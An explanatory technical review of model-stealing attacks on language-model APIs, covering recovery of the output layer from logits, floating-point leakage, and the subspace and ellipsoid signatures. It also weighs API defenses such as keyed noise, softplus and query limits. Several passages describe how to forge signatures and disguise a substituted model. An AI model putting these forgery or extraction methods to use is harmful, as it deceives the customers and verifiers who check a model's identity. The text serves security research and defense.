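An output that satisfies a model's equations very likely came from that model, because an unrelated model's output would almost never satisfy them by chance. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) call a constraint used this way a signature. The output subspace and the ellipsoid can both serve as signatures, but an outsider can learn the subspace from far fewer outputs, so the subspace is easier to fake.

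### The subspace as a signature

Two d-dimensional subspaces chosen at random meet only at the origin if v is greater than 2d. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, v is more than 15 times d. The origin is the output that makes all tokens equally likely, so any other output would fit at most one of the two models.

The subspaces of real models are not random, and successive versions of one model have similar weights, so Finlayson and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. They took an output of Pythia-70M after 120,000 training steps and tried to write it as a weighted sum of outputs from each of several Pythia checkpoints. This worked only with outputs from the same checkpoint. Outputs from the checkpoints just before and after it left a clear error, as did outputs from other similar models. The test requires enough outputs from each candidate to span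 its subspace, but it doesn't require the prompt or any weights.

A customer can use the same comparison to detect unannounced changes to a model, by sending the same prompts on two dates.

| Log-probabilities | Subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left W alone |
| Changed | Changed in a few dimensions | LoRA update of W |
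| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by adding a low-rank matrix to an existing matrix. Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient test for LoRA to future work. The last row would look the same if the provider had switched to a different model of the same width.

In *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Yang and Wu (2024) developed a test for model owners who suspect that someone is selling a copy. The owner measures how far the suspect's outputs lie from the subspace of the original W, then counts how many dimensions the outputs add to it. Yang and Wu tried this on Google's Gemma, which has d = 2,048 and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, using 300 outputs from each suspect.

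| Suspect | Distance from Gemma's subspace | Added dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 0.00008 | 1 |
| Gemma with LoRA in the attention layers | 0.00007 to 0.00011 | 1 |
| Gemma with LoRA in the last layer | 670,000 to 760,000 | 11 to 22 |
| A newer Gemma with the same architecture | 550,000 | 300 |

The distances come from full logits and the dimension counts from probabilities. Probabilities determine the logits only up to an unknown constant, which accounts for the one added dimension in the first two rows. The distances are probably squared, because an unsquared distance of 550,000 would mean that a typical logit was off by more than 1,000. If they are squared, the typical error would be about 1.5.

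The dimension count can distinguish a copy with a fine-tuned last layer from the newer Gemma, which the distance test can't do. A LoRA update of rank r adds at most r dimensions, and Yang and Wu used ranks of 16, 32 and 64. With the newer Gemma, each of the 300 outputs added a dimension. When they collected 3,000 outputs, the count stopped at 2,052, close to the full hidden size. Their algorithm as printed would give 300 for any change to the last layer, because it doesn't add each new direction to the subspace before testing the next output. The reported counts suggest that the program they ran did add them.

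A matching ellipsoid is good evidence of copying, but a mismatch doesn't rule it out. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) warned that a provider could fine-tune a stolen model slightly to avoid detection. Counting dimensions can reveal a low-rank change, but not full fine-tuning.

### Copying a subspace

Suppose a reseller advertises the toy model but runs a cheaper one. Two outputs of the real model are enough to show that its centered logits always have the form (x, y, −x − y, 0). The cheaper model produces centered logits of (1, 0.5, −1, −0.5). The reseller replaces them with the nearest vector of the right form, (0.833, 0.333, −1.167, 0). This vector ranks the tokens in the same order as the cheaper model's logits and passes the subspace test.

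For a real model, the reseller needs about d full outputs and can then use them to disguise every later output.

The ellipsoid test detects this disguise because the vector (0.833, 0.333, −1.167, 0) requires the hidden state (0.417, 0.333), which has length 0.534 instead of 1.

### Five models and their ellipsoids

Finlayson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss 20B, four open models from different developers. They also included the second-to-last checkpoint of Olmo 2 as a close match for the final version.

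The subspace alone would have distinguished most of these models, so the researchers first removed that clue. They found the tokens that all the vocabularies share, then moved each model's outputs into every other model's subspace by choosing the vector there whose probabilities for the shared tokens had the lowest cross-entropy with the original ones. Then they computed how far the length of the recovered x̂ was from 1.

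Each target model's own outputs were closer to its ellipsoid than any other model's outputs, by several orders of magnitude. Even the two Olmo checkpoints were clearly distinct. The published version plots the distances on a logarithmic axis marked at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻² and 10².

This is strong evidence against accidental matches, although it covers only five models. It is weaker evidence against deliberate ones, because the researchers chose the vectors to preserve probabilities and did not try to bring them near the ellipsoid. All five models also have public weights, so anyone can compute their ellipsoids and produce any number of matching outputs. The signature can be hard to forge only if the last layer is secret.

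### What a match establishes

The ellipsoid depends only on W, γ and β. If someone fine-tunes the attention layers of a model and leaves those three unchanged, the copy has the same ellipsoid, even if it behaves very differently. The same is true if a developer trains a new network beneath another model's last layer. A match therefore doesn't show that a provider is running the model it evaluated for safety, or that it hasn't added a hidden prompt.

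The ellipsoid can reveal changes to γ that leave the subspace unchanged. In the toy model, changing γ from (1, 1) to (2, 1) stretches the ellipse. The subspace stays the same because rescaling the columns of CW by nonzero factors doesn't change their span.

Small changes to the last layer break the match. If the third row of the toy W changes from (−1, 0) to (−1, 0.1), the first prompt's centered logits become (1.18, 0.78, −1.94, −0.02). The fourth entry is no longer 0, and the original model's test recovers a length of 0.971. A thief could also add a little noise to the outputs without changing the weights. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the signature is easy to remove, so they don't call it a fingerprint, a term they reserve for marks that are robust and hard to notice.

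### Is forgery hard?

Finlayson and colleagues (2025) define forgery as producing, without access to the model's parameters, a new output that passes the test. They argue that a forger must first fit the ellipsoid, which takes too many outputs and too much computing time for a large model.

These requirements grow polynomially with d, whereas the best known attacks on a good cryptographic system take time that grows exponentially with the length of the key. A provider can lengthen a key with little extra computation, but increasing d requires training a wider model. After fitting the ellipsoid once, the forger can sign any number of outputs until the last layer changes.

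It is also uncertain whether a forger has to fit the ellipsoid. The version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, limits the claim to "currently known methods" and acknowledges that a shortcut might exist. In their later paper on token rankings, Finlayson and colleagues (2026) write that the earlier work showed only that the ellipsoid's parameters are hard to forge, and they call forging outputs an open question.

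The earlier paper's lower bound, that finding even one new point takes on the order of d² outputs, assumes the center could be anywhere. In most current models, which have no shift β, the negative of any output also lies on the ellipsoid, so one output is enough for an exact forgery. Reversing the signs of the first toy output gives (−1.2, −0.8, 2.0, 0), which requires the hidden state (−0.6, −0.8) and passes the ellipsoid test. This output meets the definition of a forgery, although it is absurd because it gives 81 percent to token 3, the least likely token in the original output.

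Useful forgeries are possible if they only have to lie near the ellipsoid. Because of rounding and the constant ε, any verifier must accept lengths slightly different from 1, and the lower bound doesn't cover points that are only close to the surface. When β = 0, the reseller's disguised output has an allowed direction but the wrong length. Multiplying it by 1.874 gives (1.562, 0.625, −2.186, 0), which lies on the ellipse and still ranks the tokens in the reseller's order.

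The reseller doesn't know the factor 1.874, but a careless verifier could reveal it. If the verifier reports the recovered length, 0.534, the reseller only has to divide by it. If the verifier answers only yes or no, the reseller can try different factors. Covering all factors from 1 to 10 takes about 1,150 attempts if the verifier accepts an error of 0.001 in the length, or about 58,000 if it accepts 0.00002. Neither number depends on d.

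A forger could use statistics to estimate the ellipsoid from far fewer outputs than the 8.4 million needed for an exact fit when d = 4,096. If the model's hidden states covered the sphere evenly, the covariance matrix of its outputs would have the same shape as the ellipsoid. A small multiple of d outputs is enough to estimate that matrix to moderate accuracy, and an ordinary computer can invert it in seconds. The forger could then predict the length of a disguised output to within about 1 percent using 8,192 outputs, or about 0.2 percent using 100,000.

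Real hidden states are not spread evenly, which would make these predictions worse, and no one has published a test of such an attack. But the costs in the paper are for finding the exact ellipsoid. How hard it is to fool a verifier also depends on the verifier's tolerance, the precision of the outputs and the number of attempts allowed.

### The ellipsoid as a shared secret key

Finlayson and colleagues (2025) propose using the ellipsoid as the key in a message authentication system. In an ordinary system, Alice and Bob share a secret key. Alice computes a short tag from her message and the key, for example by hashing them together, and sends Bob the message and the tag. Bob repeats the calculation with his copy of the key. If he gets the same tag, the message came from someone who has the key.

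In the proposed scheme, the provider shares its ellipsoid with a verifier. Each vector of log-probabilities is a message about the next token, and its position on the ellipsoid serves as the authentication tag. The provider doesn't need to change how the model runs.

The researchers imagine a law that requires providers to deposit their ellipsoids with a trusted third party. If a user sues over a harmful output and the provider denies producing it, the third party can check the output's log-probabilities against the provider's ellipsoid.

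The test is vulnerable to replay because it checks one token position at a time. An attacker could easily collect genuine outputs by asking the model to repeat particular words, then arrange them so that their most likely tokens form a text the model never wrote. Each vector would pass the test, and none would count as a forgery because none is new. Ordinary authentication systems prevent replay by including something like a serial number in each message, but a language model's outputs have none.

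Finlayson and colleagues suggest two defenses. The provider could give the verifier a database of every output it has produced, though they admit this might be too expensive. Alternatively, the verifier could use the methods that reconstruct prompts from log-probabilities to reconstruct the first half of a reply from the log-probabilities of the second half. If the result is unlike the first half that was submitted, someone has probably tampered with the reply. This is plausible because log-probabilities contain a lot of information about the preceding text, but they report no experiment.

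A more basic problem is that anyone who can verify an output can also forge one. A verifier who knows the toy ellipse can pick any x̂ of length 1, such as (0.8, 0.6), and compute the valid output (1.6, 0.6, −2.2, 0). Verifiers can forge in any system with a shared key. In the lawsuit, the court would have to trust that the third party hadn't helped the user, and the provider would have to trust the third party with most of the model's last layer.

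Digital signatures avoid this problem because they use one key for signing and a different, public key for checking. The researchers agree that proper cryptography would give stronger guarantees, but they defend the ellipsoid because it requires no changes by the provider. That advantage matters when a provider is uncooperative, but less so in their example, since a law that can force providers to hand over their ellipsoids could also force them to sign their outputs. A provider that wanted to avoid liability could also erase the ellipsoid signature by adding a little noise to its log-probabilities.

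The scheme also requires the log-probabilities of at least d + 1 tokens at each position. A user who saved a harmful reply with only the 20 most likely tokens at each step would have too little evidence to prove which model produced it. Collecting the rest would take hundreds more queries per position, and would be possible only if the provider still offered the same model and still let users obtain the log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues list this dependence on log-probabilities among the scheme's main limitations.

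### Signatures that don't need log-probabilities

Finlayson and colleagues (2026) replace the log-probabilities with a ranking of the tokens by probability. A ranking is feasible for a model if some hidden state produces it. In the toy model, token 4's logit is always the average of the other three, so it can be neither the highest nor the lowest. Only the 12 of 24 rankings that put token 4 second or third are feasible. In a large model, the feasible share is so small that a complete ranking from one model is almost certainly infeasible for another.

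This signature is even more fragile than the ellipsoid. The researchers took 100 complete rankings from a late checkpoint of Pythia-70M, then trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than 0.000122. None of the rankings remained feasible.

A partial ranking of tokens can be enough to identify a model, but today's APIs return at most 20 tokens, which is too few. Rankings from Pythia-70M became infeasible for a model with random weights within the first 100 tokens. Related models need longer rankings to separate. A ranking from Olmo 3 8B became infeasible for its instruction-tuned version only at the 2,481st token, and finding that point took about 30 minutes of computation.

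The advantage is a stronger hardness result. Finding a matrix that makes a given set of rankings feasible is NP-hard, even for an attacker who knows every feasible ranking. In a small experiment with 128 tokens and d = 64, the researchers tried to fit a matrix to 48 rankings and succeeded in three of five attempts. None of the three fitted matrices made any of 2,000 other rankings from the true matrix feasible.

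The NP-hardness result concerns the worst case, and the researchers note that no one knows how hard typical cases are. The result applies to forging matrices, not forging outputs. Reversing a feasible ranking always gives another feasible ranking, just as reversing the signs of an output on a centered ellipsoid gives another point on that ellipsoid.

Statistical tests need less information from the API. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes sampling many one-token answers to each test prompt, first from a trusted copy of the model and later from the suspect service. The verifier accepts the service if the average difference between the two sets of answers is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine models, and using more prompts can reduce both errors.

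Other tests are designed to survive fine-tuning. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, describes one by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues that checks for a correlation between the order in which one model saw its training examples and the likelihood a second model assigns to them. A correlation indicates that the second model derives from the first. The test works after fine-tuning and can use likelihoods estimated from sampled text, but it requires part of the original training order, which usually only the developer has.

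## Defenses and what each one blocks

To recover part of the last layer, an attacker needs many log-probabilities, accurate values and outputs that satisfy linear equations. A provider can restrict access, make the values less accurate, or change the model so that the equations no longer hold. Carlini and colleagues propose defenses of each kind and warn that all of them reduce functionality.

### Withholding log-probabilities

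If an API returns no log-probabilities but accepts a logit bias, the attack still works but takes about 15 times as many queries. Without log-probabilities, ordinary customers also lose the simplest way to measure how confident the model is in an answer.

Returning the order of the tokens without their probabilities isn't safe either. Finlayson and colleagues (2026) found that complete rankings are enough to recover W approximately. Ranking only the top k tokens prevents this if k is small enough.

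An API that returns only the chosen token can even reveal the additive constant, which log-probabilities hide. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) exploit how computers round sums. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the spacing between neighboring numbers doubles at every power of two, so it is twice as large just above 32 as just below.

Suppose two tokens have logits of either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875. Both pairs give the same probabilities. We add 2 to the first logit and about 4.0000014 to the second. With the first pair, both sums round to 32, so the tie-breaking rule determines which token the model picks. With the second pair, the sums are 31.875 and about 31.8750014. These stay distinct because floating-point numbers are more finely spaced below 32, so the model picks the second token. If ties go to the first token, the model's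 choice shows which pair it started from.

Given a suitable range for the logits, this method recovers two of them exactly in at most 52 queries. Chen and Gong tested a broader search on Qwen3-0.6B with three common server programs. It succeeded on all 128 prompts with each program, using about 119 queries per prompt. They also recovered the output matrix, including its mean row, of a 260,000-parameter model up to an invertible matrix. The rule that no query can reveal the mean row therefore holds only in exact arithmetic.

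The logits must stay exactly the same from query to query. In two small models, their last digits changed with the number of queries processed together. That number could vary constantly on a busy commercial service, but Chen and Gong didn't test one.

A provider can block this leak by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed all 2,578 observed differences between logit vectors with equal probabilities, and it changed none of the model's choices under 9,216 random biases. The subtraction doesn't hide the differences between logits within a vector, so the rest of the attack still works.

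### Restricting the logit bias

Removing the logit bias is more effective. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. Ellis and colleagues later estimated hidden sizes without a bias, but at great expense and often inaccurately. Other settings can also leak information about the logits. For example, if a customer can restrict sampling to the two most likely tokens, the frequencies of those tokens reveal the difference between their logits.

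A short list of top logits still carries other information, even if the API doesn't accept a logit bias. *What do your logits know?* (2026) simulated an API that shows the top 20 logits, and reliably recovered many attributes that one might expect to be hidden.

Customers use logit bias to ban words, force answers into a fixed format and imitate the effects of fine-tuning. A block-list, which forbids chosen tokens, would preserve some of these uses. Carlini and colleagues state that it would also prevent their attack, but whether it would depends on which log-probabilities the API returns.

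Forbidding a token is the same as giving it a bias of minus infinity. Suppose the API then rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1, and the top token's log-probability rises from y to y′. The forbidden token's probability was

p = 1 − exp(y − y′)

which is the limit of Carlini and colleagues' own formula for a bias of −1.

Forbidding tokens also brings others into the list. If the toy API returns two values and we forbid token 2, it lists tokens 1 and 4 at −0.294 and −1.494. If we also forbid token 4, it lists tokens 1 and 3 at −0.040 and −3.240. The gaps within each pair, 1.2 and 3.2, are the correct logit differences.

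The provider can prevent this by reporting log-probabilities computed before it applies the block-list. But even without log-probabilities, a customer can learn the order of the tokens by repeatedly blocking the model's top choice, and a complete ranking reveals W approximately. The provider therefore also needs to limit the length of the block-list, for example to the 300 tokens that OpenAI allowed for its logit bias in 2024.

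An API could also reject requests that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper when the API allows both, so this defense would make the attack more expensive but not prevent it. It would also stop customers from restricting a classifier to its permitted labels and seeing its confidence in the same request.

A provider can also limit the number of biased queries per prompt. If each query reveals five logits, a limit of 800 queries leaves an attacker with 4,000 logits, too few to find a hidden size of 4,096. Such a limit hides only sizes above a threshold, although Carlini and colleagues describe it as hiding sizes up to that threshold. With the same 800 queries, an attacker could still find a hidden size of 2,048.

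The provider must choose the limit independently of d, or the limit will reveal d. Because an attacker can open many accounts, the provider must also pool the query records of all customers, which creates a privacy risk. Software that detects suspicious queries would remove the need for a fixed limit, but attackers have often evaded similar detectors.

### Changes that leave the linear equations intact

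Adding one random constant r to all the logits protects nothing, even if the provider draws a new r for every query. Softmax removes r before the customer sees the output. If the provider adds r to the log-probabilities instead, centering removes it:

C(ℓ + r**1**) = Cℓ + rC**1** = Cℓ

Adding a different number to each token's logit doesn't help if the numbers are the same for every prompt. They add at most one dimension to the space the outputs span, and subtracting one output from the others removes it.

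Multiplying all of a prompt's logits by one random factor works like a temperature setting. The output stays in the output subspace but moves off the ellipsoid, which would interfere with recovering W up to a rotation. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, multiplied logits of the open model Mistral-7B by factors between 1 and 11. The model's answers became much worse, but the hidden size was still visible.

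Storing the weights at lower precision doesn't help either. Carlini and colleagues compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-7B and found the same hidden size with the same number of queries. They conclude that quantization adds too little noise to matter. Rounding the entries of W also can't add dimensions, because it produces another v × d matrix, whose outputs span at most d dimensions. Only rounding after the multiplication by W can add them.

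### Noise on individual logits

The noise must vary across both tokens and prompts to break the linear equations. Carlini and colleagues simulated this defense by adding such noise to logits recovered from GPT-2, ada and babbage. They kept the noise the same for repeated queries on one prompt, then extracted W again and measured how the error depended on the noise. They call these experiments preliminary and didn't measure how the noise would affect the models' answers.

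Noise can't change any singular value by more than the noise's own largest singular value. For independent noise with standard deviation 1 on 10,000 outputs, each covering a 32,000-token vocabulary, that limit is about √10,000 + √32,000, or 279. Such noise can hide a direction whose true singular value is much smaller. Real models barely use some directions, which probably explains why noise can hide a real model's size more easily than that of Khilar's artificial model.

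If the noise is new for every query, an attacker can average it out by repeating each prompt. Boyle and colleagues therefore fix the noise for each prompt and make it unrelated across different prompts. They use a cryptographic function with a secret key to turn the hidden state into a seed, which determines the noise for every token.

The idea of adding seeded noise to the logits comes from watermarking, which marks generated text by changing the logits according to a secret rule. One well-known watermark computes its seed from the last few tokens. Computing the seed that way wouldn't work here, because an attacker could end every prompt with the same tokens and get the same noise each time.

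Boyle and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, which has d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, using 10,000 prompts of two random tokens each. They added a fixed amount to a random half of the logits. When they added 0.1, the singular values still dropped sharply at 4,096. Adding 0.5 left a bend there, and adding 1 or 2 left no visible bend. Robust PCA, a method for separating a low-rank matrix from sparse errors, did no better.

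Noise this strong reorders the tokens, which makes the model's answers worse. Boyle and colleagues tried sorting random noise into the same order as the logits, but the sorted noise by itself revealed the hidden size. This is consistent with Finlayson and colleagues' finding that rankings leak information about W.

Their final method multiplies the logits by a random factor between 1 and 4, applies the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), and then adds noise. Softplus flattens low logits but preserves their order. Without noise, an attacker can invert it. When they added a fixed 1 to half the tokens, a modified inversion still gave an estimate of about 3,600. None of their attacks worked against Gaussian noise.

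| Change to Mistral-7B | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Share of probability moved | Hidden size found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 3.40 | 0 | Yes |
| Add 1 to 25% of logits | 54.6% | 3.73 | 0.18 | No |
| Add 2 to 50% of logits | 49.3% | 4.49 | 0.34 | No |
| Gaussian noise on 25% of logits | 55.3% | 3.58 | 0.14 | No |
| Softplus alone | 57.8% | 3.26 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on 25% | 56.6% | 3.37 | 0.50 | No |

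The Gaussian noise has standard deviation 1. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Perplexity measures how poorly another model, Llama 3 8B, predicts the generated text, so lower is better.

Softplus with Gaussian noise lowers the MMLU score by only about one point, but it moves half of the probability to different tokens. The exponential of softplus(x) is eˣ + 1, so softplus adds 1 to every token's weight, including thousands of tokens that were nearly impossible before. The quality tests mostly reflect the top tokens, because the generated text used a temperature of 0.1. Customers who sample at ordinary temperatures or use the log-probabilities would notice a much larger change.

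### Weaknesses of keyed noise

The secret seed may be unstable because it is computed from the hidden state with a cryptographic function, whose output changes completely if one digit of the input changes. Chen and Gong showed that the last digits of a model's logits can depend on how many queries run together. If the same is true of the hidden state, a repeated prompt will receive new noise each time, and an attacker can again remove the noise by averaging. In a simulation with independent noise, averaging about 40 copies revealed the hidden size. Boyle and colleagues mention computing the seed from the full prompt instead, which would avoid this problem.

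The keyed noise also reportedly withstood averaging over 50 sets of outputs, but that test was weak. Each set came from different prompts, so averaging reduced the model's own variation along with the noise. The same 500,000 outputs would be more useful as one large sample, because independent noise increases the variance equally in every direction, while the model adds variance in only d of them.

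In the toy model, suppose the hidden states cover the circle evenly and each logit has noise of variance 1. After centering, the variances in the three remaining directions are 5.30, 1.70 and 1.00. Two are above the noise level, so d = 2. A real attacker might need very many prompts to detect weakly used directions, but secret seeds don't prevent this attack when the noise is purely additive. Softplus makes the attack harder because its outputs vary in more than d directions even without noise.

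Boyle and colleagues don't prove that softplus with Gaussian noise is secure, and they leave stronger attacks to future work. They tested it only on Mistral-7B and GPT-2, not on a production service. This is common; Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defenses on production services less than half as often as they test attacks.

The right amount of noise also depends on the model. Adding Gaussian noise to a quarter of the logits raised Mistral's perplexity from 3.40 to 3.58, but GPT-2's from 19.34 to 31.63. *Caliber* (2026), which studies noise as a defense against distillation, finds that existing methods need a separate setting for each model and proposes a calibration to avoid this.

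### False dimensions and nonlinear layers

A provider can also make a model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues add columns to W that are perpendicular to the existing ones, and append random numbers to the hidden state. In the toy model, if we add the column (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.3) and the random number is 1, the first prompt's centered output becomes (1.3, 0.9, −1.9, −0.3). The fourth entry is no longer always 0, so an attacker would count three dimensions instead of two.

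"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes a defense that hides a model's hidden size by adding extra weight vectors to the output matrix and appending random numbers to the final hidden vector. The paper uses it to make GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768, look like a model with a hidden size of 1,024. The added singular values must be large enough to look real but small enough not to materially affect the predictions. The attacker still learns an upper limit on the hidden size, since the method can't make a model look narrower. The random numbers also need to stay the same when a query is repeated, or the attacker can remove them by averaging. Generating them from a secret key and the prompt could ensure this.

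Customers lose little except some accuracy in the log-probabilities. Someone who knows W can still use the ellipsoid test if the extra columns sum to zero, because the pseudoinverse ignores anything perpendicular to the columns of CW. Adding independent noise to every logit would make the test less reliable.

Putting a nonlinear function between two output layers would remove the linear equations. The first layer would turn the d numbers of the hidden state into t numbers, and the second would turn those into v logits. Carlini and colleagues require t to be larger than v, so for Llama 3's vocabulary the second matrix would have more than 16 billion entries, compared with 1.05 billion in the 70-billion-parameter model's W. A smaller t would make the matrix smaller, but the attacker would then count at most t dimensions. Logit capping also breaks the equations and adds almost no computation,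 but an attacker who finds the missing constant can undo it.

Finlayson and colleagues (2024) suggest architectures without a softmax bottleneck, such as models that work with bytes instead of tokens. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the vocabulary size v would be smaller than the hidden dimension d, and the outputs could fill the whole space. The API could keep all its features, but the provider would have to train a new model.

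### Whether to defend at all

Carlini and colleagues treat the leak as a vulnerability. They argue that malicious attackers would probably have discovered it anyway, and that the stolen layer could make other attacks more effective. An attacker might also learn how a provider's fine-tuning service works by checking whether the last layer changes. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether any of this is more dangerous than distillation, which needs only ordinary access.

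Finlayson and colleagues (2024) prefer to see the leak as a feature because it lets customers detect unannounced updates and check which model they are using. They think this outweighs the harm to providers. Knowing the hidden size doesn't help a competitor improve its own model. Cheaper full outputs do help with distillation and with reconstructing prompts, but those threats already existed. They conclude that providers don't need to change their APIs.

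Their argument about harm has weakened since then. Nazir and colleagues used the same linear structure to reconstruct hidden prompts more efficiently and much more accurately than before, and such improvements to a known attack can matter a great deal.

Some of the benefits for customers don't require the leak. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) detects model changes from the average log-probabilities of a single output token. The test can detect one step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It needs neither a logit bias nor thousands of tokens, so a provider could allow it while blocking the extraction of W.

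Identifying a particular model takes a ranking of more than the 20 tokens that APIs return today. Finlayson and colleagues (2026) propose returning rankings long enough to identify the model but too short to reveal W.

Zhou and colleagues write that customers can see what the provider ran only through the API. They also found that all the cryptographic and hardware protections against a dishonest provider require that provider's cooperation. Several of the newest models from OpenAI and Google return no log-probabilities, so their customers can't use Chauvin and colleagues' test either.
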